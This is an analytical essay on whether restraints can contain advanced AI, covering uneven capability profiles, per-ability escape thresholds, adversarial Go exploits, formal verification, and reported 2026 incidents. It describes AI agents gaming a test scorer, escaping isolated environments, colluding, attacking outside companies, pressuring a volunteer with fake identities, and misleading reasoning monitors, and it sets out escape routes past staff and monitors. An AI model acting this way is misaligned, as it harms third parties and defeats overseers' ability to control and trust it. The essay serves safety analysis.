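People often call this unevenness the "jagged frontier". Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School and his co-authors introduced the term in a 2023 study of 758 management consultants. Helen Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, credits the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with helping to popularize it. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that in the 2023 study, consultants who used GPT-4 on a product-development exercise worked about 25 per cent faster, and graders rated their work about 32 per cent higher.

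On another task, the consultants had to combine spreadsheets with hints in interview notes. Those without AI were right 84.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.6 per cent for those with GPT-4 and 60 per cent for those who also got a short guide to using it. The consultants had no obvious way to tell whether GPT-4 would help or hurt on a given task. Overseers who rely on AI helpers face the same problem, since a helper could make them worse at some of the checks they use it for.

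AI abilities were still very uneven in late 2026. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a British government test on the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. The two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Conditions favored the model, because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave it a head start.

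A week earlier, Google DeepMind had published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 very easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single attempt. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and close variants of a question, their average fell to 85.8 per cent. Problems with visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The researchers picked questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so models probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary easy tasks.

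Abilities can be uneven even within one subject. A few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026). He found the solutions extraordinarily impressive but doubted that the models were better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, because models that good and that fast would have produced a flood of results. He expected his remarks to become outdated quickly, and the Navier–Stokes proof followed the next month.

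A weakness protects overseers only if an escape requires the missing skill, and breaking into a network doesn't require counting objects in a picture. Unreliability may matter more, because an AI that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 13 per cent of the time. That error rate might hardly slow an AI's hacking, since it can often retry a failed step, but could stop it from hiding a plan, since a single mistake may reveal the plan.

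### Wentworth's objection to the single line

Carlsmith's essays represent capability as a single line. In an online exchange with him, the alignment researcher John Wentworth called this an obvious oversimplification, though a reasonable one for a toy model if people remember it is a toy. He was more troubled by the limit Carlsmith marks on the line, the highest capability a developer can handle safely, because a company might be able to manage an AI if everyone followed the best current understanding, but not with its actual staff and habits. Companies also have different limits, and humanity's survival depends on all of them.

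Carlsmith replied that he had listed many of these complications in an earlier essay, including that capability has several dimensions. He had tried more complicated models and preferred the simple one. He still found it natural to think of risk as rising with capability, and of safety work as having to keep up.

That defense is fair for a diagram that explains a strategy. But a developer deciding whether to run a particular AI needs more detail, because two AIs at the same point on the line may differ in whether they can escape.

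### A breaking level for each ability

The notation still works if we apply it separately to each ability that matters for escape, such as hacking, persuasion, long-term planning, concealment and speed. Let c_i be the AI's level in ability i, and let B_i be the level at which it can get past the restraints that depend on its being weaker in that ability.

Evaluators already test some abilities separately. The AI Security Institute has built a benchmark for early signs of self-replication, tried methods for detecting AIs that underperform on purpose, and studied AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants.

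Here are two invented AIs, on a scale where 100 is a top human expert:

| Ability | Breaking level | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 120 | 140 | 115 |
| Persuasion | 110 | 40 | 130 |
| Long planning | 100 | 60 | 120 |
| Concealment | 110 | 50 | 70 |
| Speed | 150 | 110 | 165 |
| Average | 118 | 80 | 120 |

Someone who compared only the averages would expect the restraints to hold the Specialist easily and to fail against the Generalist. Whether that is right depends on what an escape requires:

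- If any one ability is enough, the restraints fail when c_i ≥ B_i for at least one ability. Both AIs escape, and the averages gave no warning about the Specialist.
- If an escape takes all five abilities, the restraints fail only when c_i ≥ B_i for every one of them. Neither AI escapes, because the Specialist falls short in four abilities and the Generalist in hacking and concealment.

Real restraints usually leave several possible escape routes, each requiring different abilities. For example, an AI might be able to break through the network's defenses, which takes only hacking, or slowly win the staff's trust until they widen its permissions, which takes persuasion, long-term planning and concealment. The Specialist gets out through the network. The Generalist's average is 40 points higher, but it stays contained because it is not quite good enough at hacking and conceals its intentions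 too badly to fool the staff for long.

Overseers can also change what a route requires. If they add a security team that disconnects the network soon after an alarm, the AI needs speed as well as hacking skill. The Specialist's speed is 110 and the route now requires 150, so the restraints hold it too. The Zero Energy test had no team watching, so it came closer to measuring hacking skill alone.

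Each ability also improves at its own rate. Suppose an AI is 10 points below the breaking level for hacking and gains 20 points a year, and is 40 points below the breaking level for concealment and gains 10 a year. It will reach the first level in six months and the second in four years. Its restraints will last six months if either ability is enough to defeat them, and four years if the AI needs both.

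Even this model is too simple, because one ability can partly replace another. An AI that hacks well enough to switch off a monitor has less need to hide from it, so the level of concealment skill at which restraints fail depends on how well the AI can hack.

### One ability or several together

Pachocki thinks an AI can become very useful or very dangerous without exceeding every human ability: "it just needs to surpass enough of them." He doesn't specify which abilities are enough, but he says models are becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of computer systems, which will let agents affect much of the world without a body. In a 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face, he writes, the agents respected a limit on manipulating people but overstepped others, so some breaches evidently don't require persuasion.

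Google DeepMind has relied on the idea that an AI needs several abilities together to cause serious harm. In its 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company argued that an AI with bad goals would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances. If so, the company only has to show that the model lacks one of them.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) disputes the need for such stealth. It cites a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and a 2012 software error at the trading firm Knight Capital that sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither failure required concealment, only access to an important system when the ordinary checks failed.

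Both examples were accidents, and nothing resisted the engineers who fixed them. An AI trying to keep power might have to stay hidden for much longer. But the examples show that a list of necessary abilities can include some that aren't needed, and a developer who relies on such a list will be overconfident.

Developers' confidence that an AI can't escape depends heavily on whether escape takes any one of the five abilities or all of them. Suppose they are 90 per cent sure, for each ability, that their AI is below the breaking level. If the five are independent, the chance that the AI can escape is 41 per cent if any one ability is enough, and 1 in 100,000 if it needs all five. But the same training improves many abilities at once, so an AI that has one is more likely to have the others, and the chance that it has all five could be as high as 10 per cent.

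### Shaping the profile

If the danger comes from certain combinations of abilities, developers could try to build AIs without those combinations. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, a proposal from early 2025, Mateusz imagines a space with one dimension for each ability. Some combinations deliver much of the benefit of superintelligence, and others could cause a catastrophe. The "Goldilocks Zone" contains the combinations that are useful but not yet catastrophic. An AI can stay in this zone if it is weak in the abilities that would complete a dangerous combination.

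For each use, Mateusz lists required and forbidden abilities. An AI that searches for new drugs has to understand the scientific literature and design experiments. It should be bad at modeling human psychology and unable to copy itself to other computers, and it doesn't need training on politics or society. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, already fits the description, since it is very useful to biologists and will not cause a catastrophe by itself. Mateusz also wants people to be able to interrupt an AI before it does unacceptable damage, in case developers misjudge its abilities.

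The proposal is weaker where the required and forbidden abilities overlap. Mateusz's programming agent must write good software but be unable to plant flaws in it. A programmer who knows how to avoid a flaw knows most of what it takes to plant one, much as Yudkowsky's program that drives red cars can also drive blue ones. Mateusz calls such fields high-risk and accepts that bounded AI could automate only the parts of safety research that people can reliably check. This is a large concession because safety research is the main thing Carlsmith and Christiano want from restrained AIs.

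Developers would also have to want AIs like this. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case note that situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make an AI more useful, so companies are working to improve them. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research with more effort, but that it prioritizes self-improvement and automated alignment research. Companies can evidently choose, to some extent, which abilities to improve, but OpenAI is choosing one that could speed up progress in all the others.

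Mateusz adds that the whole system matters, not just the model. Tools can give a model abilities it lacks by itself, and monitoring can limit what it can do. Overseers who test a model only once may therefore miss an ability it later gains from a new tool.

Developers may also add a missing ability suddenly. *The Shape of AI* (Mollick, 2025) uses the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for a single weakness that holds back a whole system. Companies concentrate on such weaknesses, and fixing one can suddenly make the system much more capable. In the table, raising the Generalist's concealment from 70 to 110 would add only 8 points to its average but would open the route through the staff.

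Something similar happened with hacking. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* records that in late 2025 the best models still struggled with realistic, multi-stage cyber challenges. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, and by December the two OpenAI models had completed the institute's hardest simulated attack. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Two models released after that substantially exceeded the trend.

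### How amateurs beat a superhuman Go program

Even within one ability, an AI can be far stronger than people on average and still have a serious weakness. The Go program KataGo is stronger than AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol, yet an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, defeated KataGo in 2022. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) explains how he did it.

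The researchers trained another AI, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo, and whenever it won consistently, they gave it a stronger version to play. The adversary learned to get KataGo to build a ring of stones that it wrongly treated as safe. The adversary won every game against a version about as good as a top European professional, 96 per cent of games against a superhuman version and 72 per cent against a much stronger one. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and learned to use the trick without a computer.

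The adversary was otherwise a weak player, and the researchers could beat it fairly easily. So amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs who don't know the trick. No single scale can rank these three players, and that includes the Elo ratings that Engels and colleagues used for their oversight games.

Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* describes three defenses that the researchers had tested by 2024. KataGo's developers had trained it on positions from the attacks, but a new adversary still beat it 91 per cent of the time. The researchers then alternated between training KataGo and training new adversaries for nine rounds, and the final adversary won 81 per cent of the time. They also built a new program with a different kind of neural network, but an adversary beat it 78 per cent of the time with another attack. David Wu, who created KataGo,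 calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

Overseers can't count on finding a similar trick against a dangerous AI. The Go researchers' adversary needed about 500 million training steps to reliably beat a strongly superhuman KataGo. Each version of KataGo it faced was a fixed copy that could not adapt or recognize that anyone was looking for its weaknesses, and every game had a clear winner. Overseers can also run copies of their AI many times, but the AI may recognize a test and behave differently. A test for secret preparations is also much harder to score than a game of Go.

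A trick that works on one AI may not work on another. Without further training, the adversary that beat KataGo won only 6 and 4 per cent of its games against two other superhuman Go programs. KataGo also had to finish the game after the trick had worked, but an AI with several ways to escape its restraints can try another.

The result is more worrying when the monitor is an AI. Gleave and colleagues warn that if a helper AI that judges another AI's work has a flaw like KataGo's, the other AI can score better by exploiting the flaw than by doing its job. An AI could therefore defeat a far more capable monitor, so restraints could fail even without a capability gap in the AI's favor.

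### The shared claim for separate abilities

If abilities are considered separately, the claim becomes that restraints hold as long as every way of escaping them requires some ability the AI lacks, and fail once the AI has all the abilities needed for at least one way of escaping.

The half about vast gaps still holds up well after this change. An AI vastly better than its overseers at all five abilities would pass every reachable breaking level, whether an escape takes one ability or several. It is less certain that any AI will be that much better at all five. Mollick discusses a drawing by Tomas Pueyo in which AI stays uneven but grows until even its weakest abilities exceed people's. Mollick thinks AI may never be able to do everything people can, for example because language models don't permanently learn from new tasks. But an AI that never catches up at everything could still have all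 the abilities it needs for one escape.

Restraints that work when the capability gap is small can be relied on only if the gap is small in every ability that matters. An AI that is slightly better than people on average might be far better at hacking, so restraints that depend on computer security may not hold it. This is a problem for any proposal to cap AI with a single number. Overseers can do better by listing the ways an AI could get past their restraints and testing for the abilities each one requires, but the list will omit any superhuman strategy that nobody has thought of.

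## Whether more intelligence keeps making escape easier

People who expect restraints to fail against a vastly superhuman AI assume that extra intelligence keeps improving its chances of escape. Skeptics answer that many skills have a ceiling, a level of performance that nothing can exceed. According to AI Impacts, a superintelligence might not have much of an advantage over people with narrow AI tools if those people are already near the ceiling at many skills, but they are in serious trouble if they are far below it.

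A ceiling on an AI's abilities protects overseers only if it is below their breaking level. Suppose nothing can score above 105 at persuasion, on the scale where 100 is a top human expert. No AI could then talk its way past overseers whose breaking level is 110, but one could still persuade a tired operator working alone whose breaking level is 60. Ordinary people playing the AI won some of the AI-box games, so a lone gatekeeper would be at risk even if no AI could ever be more persuasive than a person.

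### Tasks with no room for extra skill

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses tic-tac-toe, which Engels and colleagues also mention, as an example of a task people already do almost perfectly. Two careful children can draw every game, so a superintelligence could not play better.

Some restraints may be no easier for a more intelligent AI to escape. Suppose a lock opens only for a random 128-bit key. There are about 3 × 10^38 possible keys, all equally likely. An AI that tried a trillion keys a second for a billion years would have about one chance in ten billion of finding the right one. A more intelligent AI guessing at the same speed would have no better chance.

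But the AI doesn't have to guess. It might get the key from someone who knows it, or find a mistake in the program that checks the key. Extra intelligence is useless against the lock only if there is no way around it, and for an AI running on a computer, whether there is a way around it depends largely on software.

### Software that nobody can crash

A proof can rule out a whole class of mistakes that attackers would otherwise search for. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use.

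Developers usually test such libraries by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it fail. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Theorem proved that 239 fuzz-test programs will exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check.

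The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could cover only a tiny fraction of them. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes proofs that nobody had to read, because Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked every step.

If the proof's assumptions hold, no input can crash these programs. Even a superintelligence searching for one would fail, so the breaking level for this kind of attack is infinite.

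The proofs rest on demanding assumptions, however. They cover programs that do one thing at a time on a model of a RISC-V processor. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that most people run these libraries on other processors, with a different standard library.

Leip's firm, Zellic, and its partner V12 are working on proofs for x86 processors, which are much more common but harder to model. In their setting, a routine that compares two pieces of text has 316 instructions, while a simpler RISC-V version has 14. Their first published proof also assumes that nothing outside the program interferes with it, but an AI might try to escape by causing such interference.

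People also have to trust whatever the proof relies on. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, lists the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof checker. This trusted part can be much smaller than the proof itself. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, report that Google DeepMind's 6.5 million lines of proof for the messaging app Signal depend on about 26,000 trusted lines.

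A flaw in the trusted part can still be serious. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a data-compression library, exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software the library ran on.

A program can also be dangerous without crashing, for example by sending confidential files to anyone who asks. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers mistakes like this, where software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave. Automated tools rarely detect them. To prove that a program has none, someone first has to write the rules down, and may leave one out.

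### A hundred thousand flaws

Most software has no such proofs. In November 2026, the technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the number of flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000 by mid-month. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

If people had already been nearly as good at finding flaws as possible, better tools would have turned up few new ones. The count of recorded flaws is therefore evidence that extra capability still helps against ordinary software. The evidence is imperfect because the count also rises when more people search, even if they search no better. Recording a flaw also often leads someone to fix it, which makes escape harder.

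Attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded software flaws, or roughly 1,400 out of 100,000. This low rate is less reassuring for overseers than for most software users, because an AI may need only one flaw in the system that confines it.

Proofs can raise the breaking level for hacking, without limit for the attacks they rule out. But the count of recorded flaws suggests that this level was lower than many overseers would have assumed, because most of those flaws probably existed before anyone recorded them. Overseers can respond by making the software that confines an AI small and simple enough for someone to prove its important properties.

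### Chaos limits every planner

Heninger and Johnson focus more on tasks that are too hard for anyone. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so even an excellent forecaster soon can't predict what will happen. Weather simulations are useful for several days, but after about ten days they are less accurate than a guess from historical averages.

AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* gives a simpler example. Each time the ball hits one of the disks on the table, the uncertainty in its position grows by a factor of about five. If the uncertainty starts at u, after n bounces it is

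u × 5^n

An atom-sized uncertainty in the ball's position grows to the size of a disk after 12 bounces. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely lets a player predict only about four more bounces. Quantum physics rules out perfect precision, so intelligence can't remove this limit on prediction.

Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important parts of human behavior unpredictable. If so, an AI might never reach Yudkowsky's Bayesian Boundary, the point at which it can predict everything its programmers might say. But they acknowledge that researchers have not settled how chaotic the brain as a whole is. An AI could also do well with averages. Even if it can't predict what a particular guard will do, it might still know that one guard in ten will ignore an alarm.

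*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that the limits on prediction are real but denies that they would stop an AI from outsmarting humanity. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that an AI could work around them, because a good planner chooses plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

Another reply, from a commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, is that people need to forecast events less when they have more control over them. A pinball player with flippers only has to predict the ball's path until it next comes within reach. An AI that can watch its overseers react and adjust its plan is in a similar position. This reply is much weaker if the AI can send only one message and never learns what happened.

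Chaos also gives little protection against quick plans. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the British government's hardest simulated network in a little over five hours, and even the weather, which is chaotic, can be forecast further ahead than that.

Overseers can be unpredictable themselves if they use a physical source of randomness to choose which of the AI's actions to inspect. Greater intelligence can't help the AI guess those choices, but it can still help the AI find a plan with fewer harmful actions, or one whose harmful actions look innocent.

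### Winning without a queen

A restrained AI also starts with very few resources. Its overseers control the computers, the money and the power supply, and skeptics argue that this advantage could make up for a large difference in skill. Chess offers a way to measure this, because the stronger player can give "odds" by starting without one of its pieces.

The open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero has versions designed to play this way. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess:

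| Leela's handicap | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | Blitz | Leela won 14–2 |
| Rook | Blitz | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| Queen | Bullet, even faster than blitz | Drawn match |

The Elo formula used for the oversight games puts Nakamura's performance about 340 points below Leela's at knight odds and 130 points below at rook odds. Starting a rook ahead instead of a knight ahead was therefore worth around 200 points to him. The estimate is rough because the matches were short and Leela had better hardware for the rook games.

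Leela wins largely because its opponents make mistakes. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes how the program keeps the position so complicated that its opponents eventually overlook something. No player beat it with an accuracy score below 97 per cent, and some lost with scores above 90. Overseers with a large advantage might lose it the same way, through a series of small errors.

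More time to think seems to help the weaker player. In January 2025, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin played slow games against Leela at knight odds and led 4–3 with one game left, according to a message quoted in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). Benjamin is a weaker player than Nakamura but did far better with the same handicap. Overseers who can pause an AI while they think have a similar advantage, but only if they notice that they need to pause it.

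The handicaps have kept growing. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games against a version of the engine that gives up its queen for a knight.

These results count against the idea that a moderate advantage in resources is enough, but they don't show that skill can overcome any disadvantage. A player with only a king left cannot win, however skilled, and a tightly restrained AI may be closer to that position than to Leela's.

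Unlike chess players, overseers also don't have to win, because a draw keeps the AI contained. Nakamura avoided defeat in seven of his fourteen games at rook odds, which is respectable in chess, but a restraint that failed half the time would be useless against a dangerous AI.

Chess also leaves out some of the ways an AI could gain resources, such as persuading an employee to help it.

### Persuasion and forecasting

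In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will become superhuman at forecasting and persuasion, because they think people are already close to the limit of what is possible. In their view, most of the remaining error comes from randomness, which no amount of intelligence can remove. If they are right, an AI will have trouble both manipulating its overseers and planning around them.

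They also criticized earlier tests of AI persuasion because participants had too little at stake. In some, people only had to say whether they believed a claim, and in others the most they could lose was a £20 bonus that would go to charity. Persuading someone under those conditions is very different from persuading them to help a dangerous AI escape. A critic replied in *AI is not normal technology* that the evidence would soon prove both of their predictions wrong.

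The largest body of data is on political persuasion. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, in which 19 language models argued about 707 political issues. The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims.

Beckwith, in *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*, reports that persuasiveness depended mainly on training after the initial phase and on the choice of prompt, and less on model size or on tailoring arguments to the individual. The University of Oxford quotes the research team as saying that very small models can become as persuasive as massive ones with the right training.

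This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because it suggests that a more capable AI will not automatically be much more persuasive. But the untrained models had not reached a ceiling, since special training still improved them. The result also makes persuasiveness harder to predict from an AI's general ability, because a modest system could be very persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. Overseers might therefore catch a manipulative AI by checking its facts, though an AI that misleads people with true statements would be harder to catch.

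Such studies find real but limited effects. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a separate experiment, published in *Nature*, with more than 2,000 people. About six minutes with a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her. Participants had nothing to lose by changing a survey answer, so neither study tests whether AI can get people to act against their own interests.

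A limit on how accurately anyone can forecast elections would also do little to prevent most escapes. An AI trying to escape is more likely to need to predict which logs its overseers will read that night, which may be much easier. Even if it forecast no better than a good human team, it might evaluate thousands of plans in the time the team took to discuss one, and choose the most promising.

### Long-range plans

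*AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (Barak and Edelman, 2022) makes a similar argument about strategy. Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in fields such as hacking and software engineering, where someone can judge each piece of work on its own. But they expect its advantage to shrink for plans that take years and involve many people, because the world is too unpredictable for elaborate strategies. In their view, an AI with long-term goals would have to compete with people who have excellent short-term AI tools, and it might have no decisive advantage over them.

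Barak and Edelman cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance examinations as evidence. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leading a large organization, its leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent.

The scores suggest that leadership depends on more than ability. However, executives of the smallest companies scored only 0.4 standard deviations above average in the same data, so ability may still matter for the biggest jobs. Differences among Swedish men are also weak evidence about what a mind far outside the human range could do.

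Even if Barak and Edelman are right, their argument applies mainly to slow takeovers, because an AI that can break out in an afternoon doesn't need a ten-year strategy. Barak and Edelman recognized the danger from hacking and suggested that people could use AI to prove far more software secure, as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others have begun to do.

### An escape needs only one route

A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay replied that an AI has to find only one kind of strategy that gives it a significant advantage, so skeptics have to show that no kind does. The reply applies to every argument in this section.

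An escape route is closed to every possible AI if it requires at least one ability whose ceiling is below its breaking level. Restraints hold at every level of intelligence only if every route is closed in this way.

In the earlier example of the Specialist and the Generalist, the route through the staff required persuasion. If persuasion can never exceed 105 and its breaking level is 110, that route is permanently closed. The Specialist can still escape through the network, which takes only hacking. Overseers could close the network route too, with software proven secure against every attack, but the AI might then find a third route that nobody had thought of.

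This is a strong reply to anyone who infers from one ceiling that restraints will always hold, but it does not prove that every set of restraints has a way out. Some may have none, just as no strategy beats a perfect player at tic-tac-toe. Overseers have a better chance of closing every route if the AI runs on an isolated computer and can send only formal proofs to a proof checker.

But few kinds of work can be done through such a narrow channel. Most safety research needs experiments, computing power and discussion with people, and a more intelligent AI can exploit each of these.

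## What the escapes and monitoring failures of 2026 show

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish on their own.

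The models were not superintelligent. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, did some of it. The restraints therefore failed at a much smaller capability gap than the ones Vinge, Chalmers and Bostrom described. Restraints may fail at a surprisingly low level of capability, or OpenAI may have built its restraints poorly and not watched them closely enough.

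### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring the models' hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym and had switched off some of the safeguards that protect its commercial models. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they exploited previously unknown flaws in a shared internal service, which let them exchange messages and reach the internet.

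The agents were trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents worked out how to get the answers by cheating, but wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn more about the scorer, and the attack did not improve their scores.

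METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

OpenAI's technical report describes the harm. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. On 19 July, agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

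Some defenses worked. Hugging Face's systems denied some of the agents' requests for deeper access, and a change that agents proposed to its source code never went into use. Some agents that the restraints had failed to stop also declined to take part once they saw what the others were doing, because of their own goals. Hundreds of other agents carried on.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a day after one of its security tools raised an alert. It shut down the research model and paused training of its latest models for two weeks. It also began to require automated monitoring of capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

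### A second escape after the repairs

OpenAI announced its improved security on 18 August. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but said that serious preventive controls "still seem to be missing" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the first such escape OpenAI had disclosed since the August improvements. The company blamed a gap in its network restrictions.

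Sending questions to a chatbot is much less serious than attacking a company, but the overseers' response also went wrong. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) says monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

OpenAI paused training again until it could confirm that it had closed the gap and tested the system further. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to need more pauses as AI develops.

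Kahn writes that OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of other incidents, some of which affected government websites or leaked private images from ChatGPT users. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes roughly 17,000 posts that outside researchers found on a long-dormant German wiki. OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behavior. The public record of escapes is therefore probably incomplete, and companies' own disclosures are a poor basis for estimating how often restraints fail.

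### Tests with the internet left open

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents in which Claude gained access to real organizations' systems. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

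In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. The public registry that hosted the software removed it automatically after about an hour.

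Anthropic's first search had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 77 years of full-time work. Overseers working at this scale depend on AI even to find out whether their restraints have failed. METR also had to delegate much of its analysis of the Hugging Face attack to AI agents that it called "often-unreliable".

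The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in tests where it deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its security alert and found no resulting real-world harm. It warned, however, that the margin of safety was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance.

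These cases show that a capable AI can do harm when people wrongly believe it is contained or assume it will stay within its task. They show little about how capable an AI must be to break through a barrier, because there was no barrier between the agents and the internet.

Anthropic also has some evidence of restraints holding. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a review of recent internal tests found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandboxes to reach outside systems. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence that the sandboxes can hold if few of those models were trying to get out.

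Anthropic briefly paused some tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. It also built a monitor that blocks apparent escape attempts before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The company acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Several of the new safeguards use AI monitors to read what a model writes as it works through a task. Monitorability is how well overseers can tell what a model is doing and why from such evidence. The Hugging Face agents would have been fairly easy to monitor. Some wrote that the attack was probably unauthorized, and OpenAI found that the agents were very explicit about trying to trick the scorer. But OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors on those tests.

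Pachocki wrote in September that OpenAI was finding written reasoning harder to rely on. Anthropic's experience suggests several ways this can happen.

A model's reasoning may mislead a monitor that reads all of it. While publishing the malicious software, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested monitors designed to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitors caught the other incidents but missed this one because the model's reasoning led them to classify the harm as not real.

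Anthropic then tested whether the model's stated belief explained its behavior. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the earlier context, and they were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. It also replayed parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more readily but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

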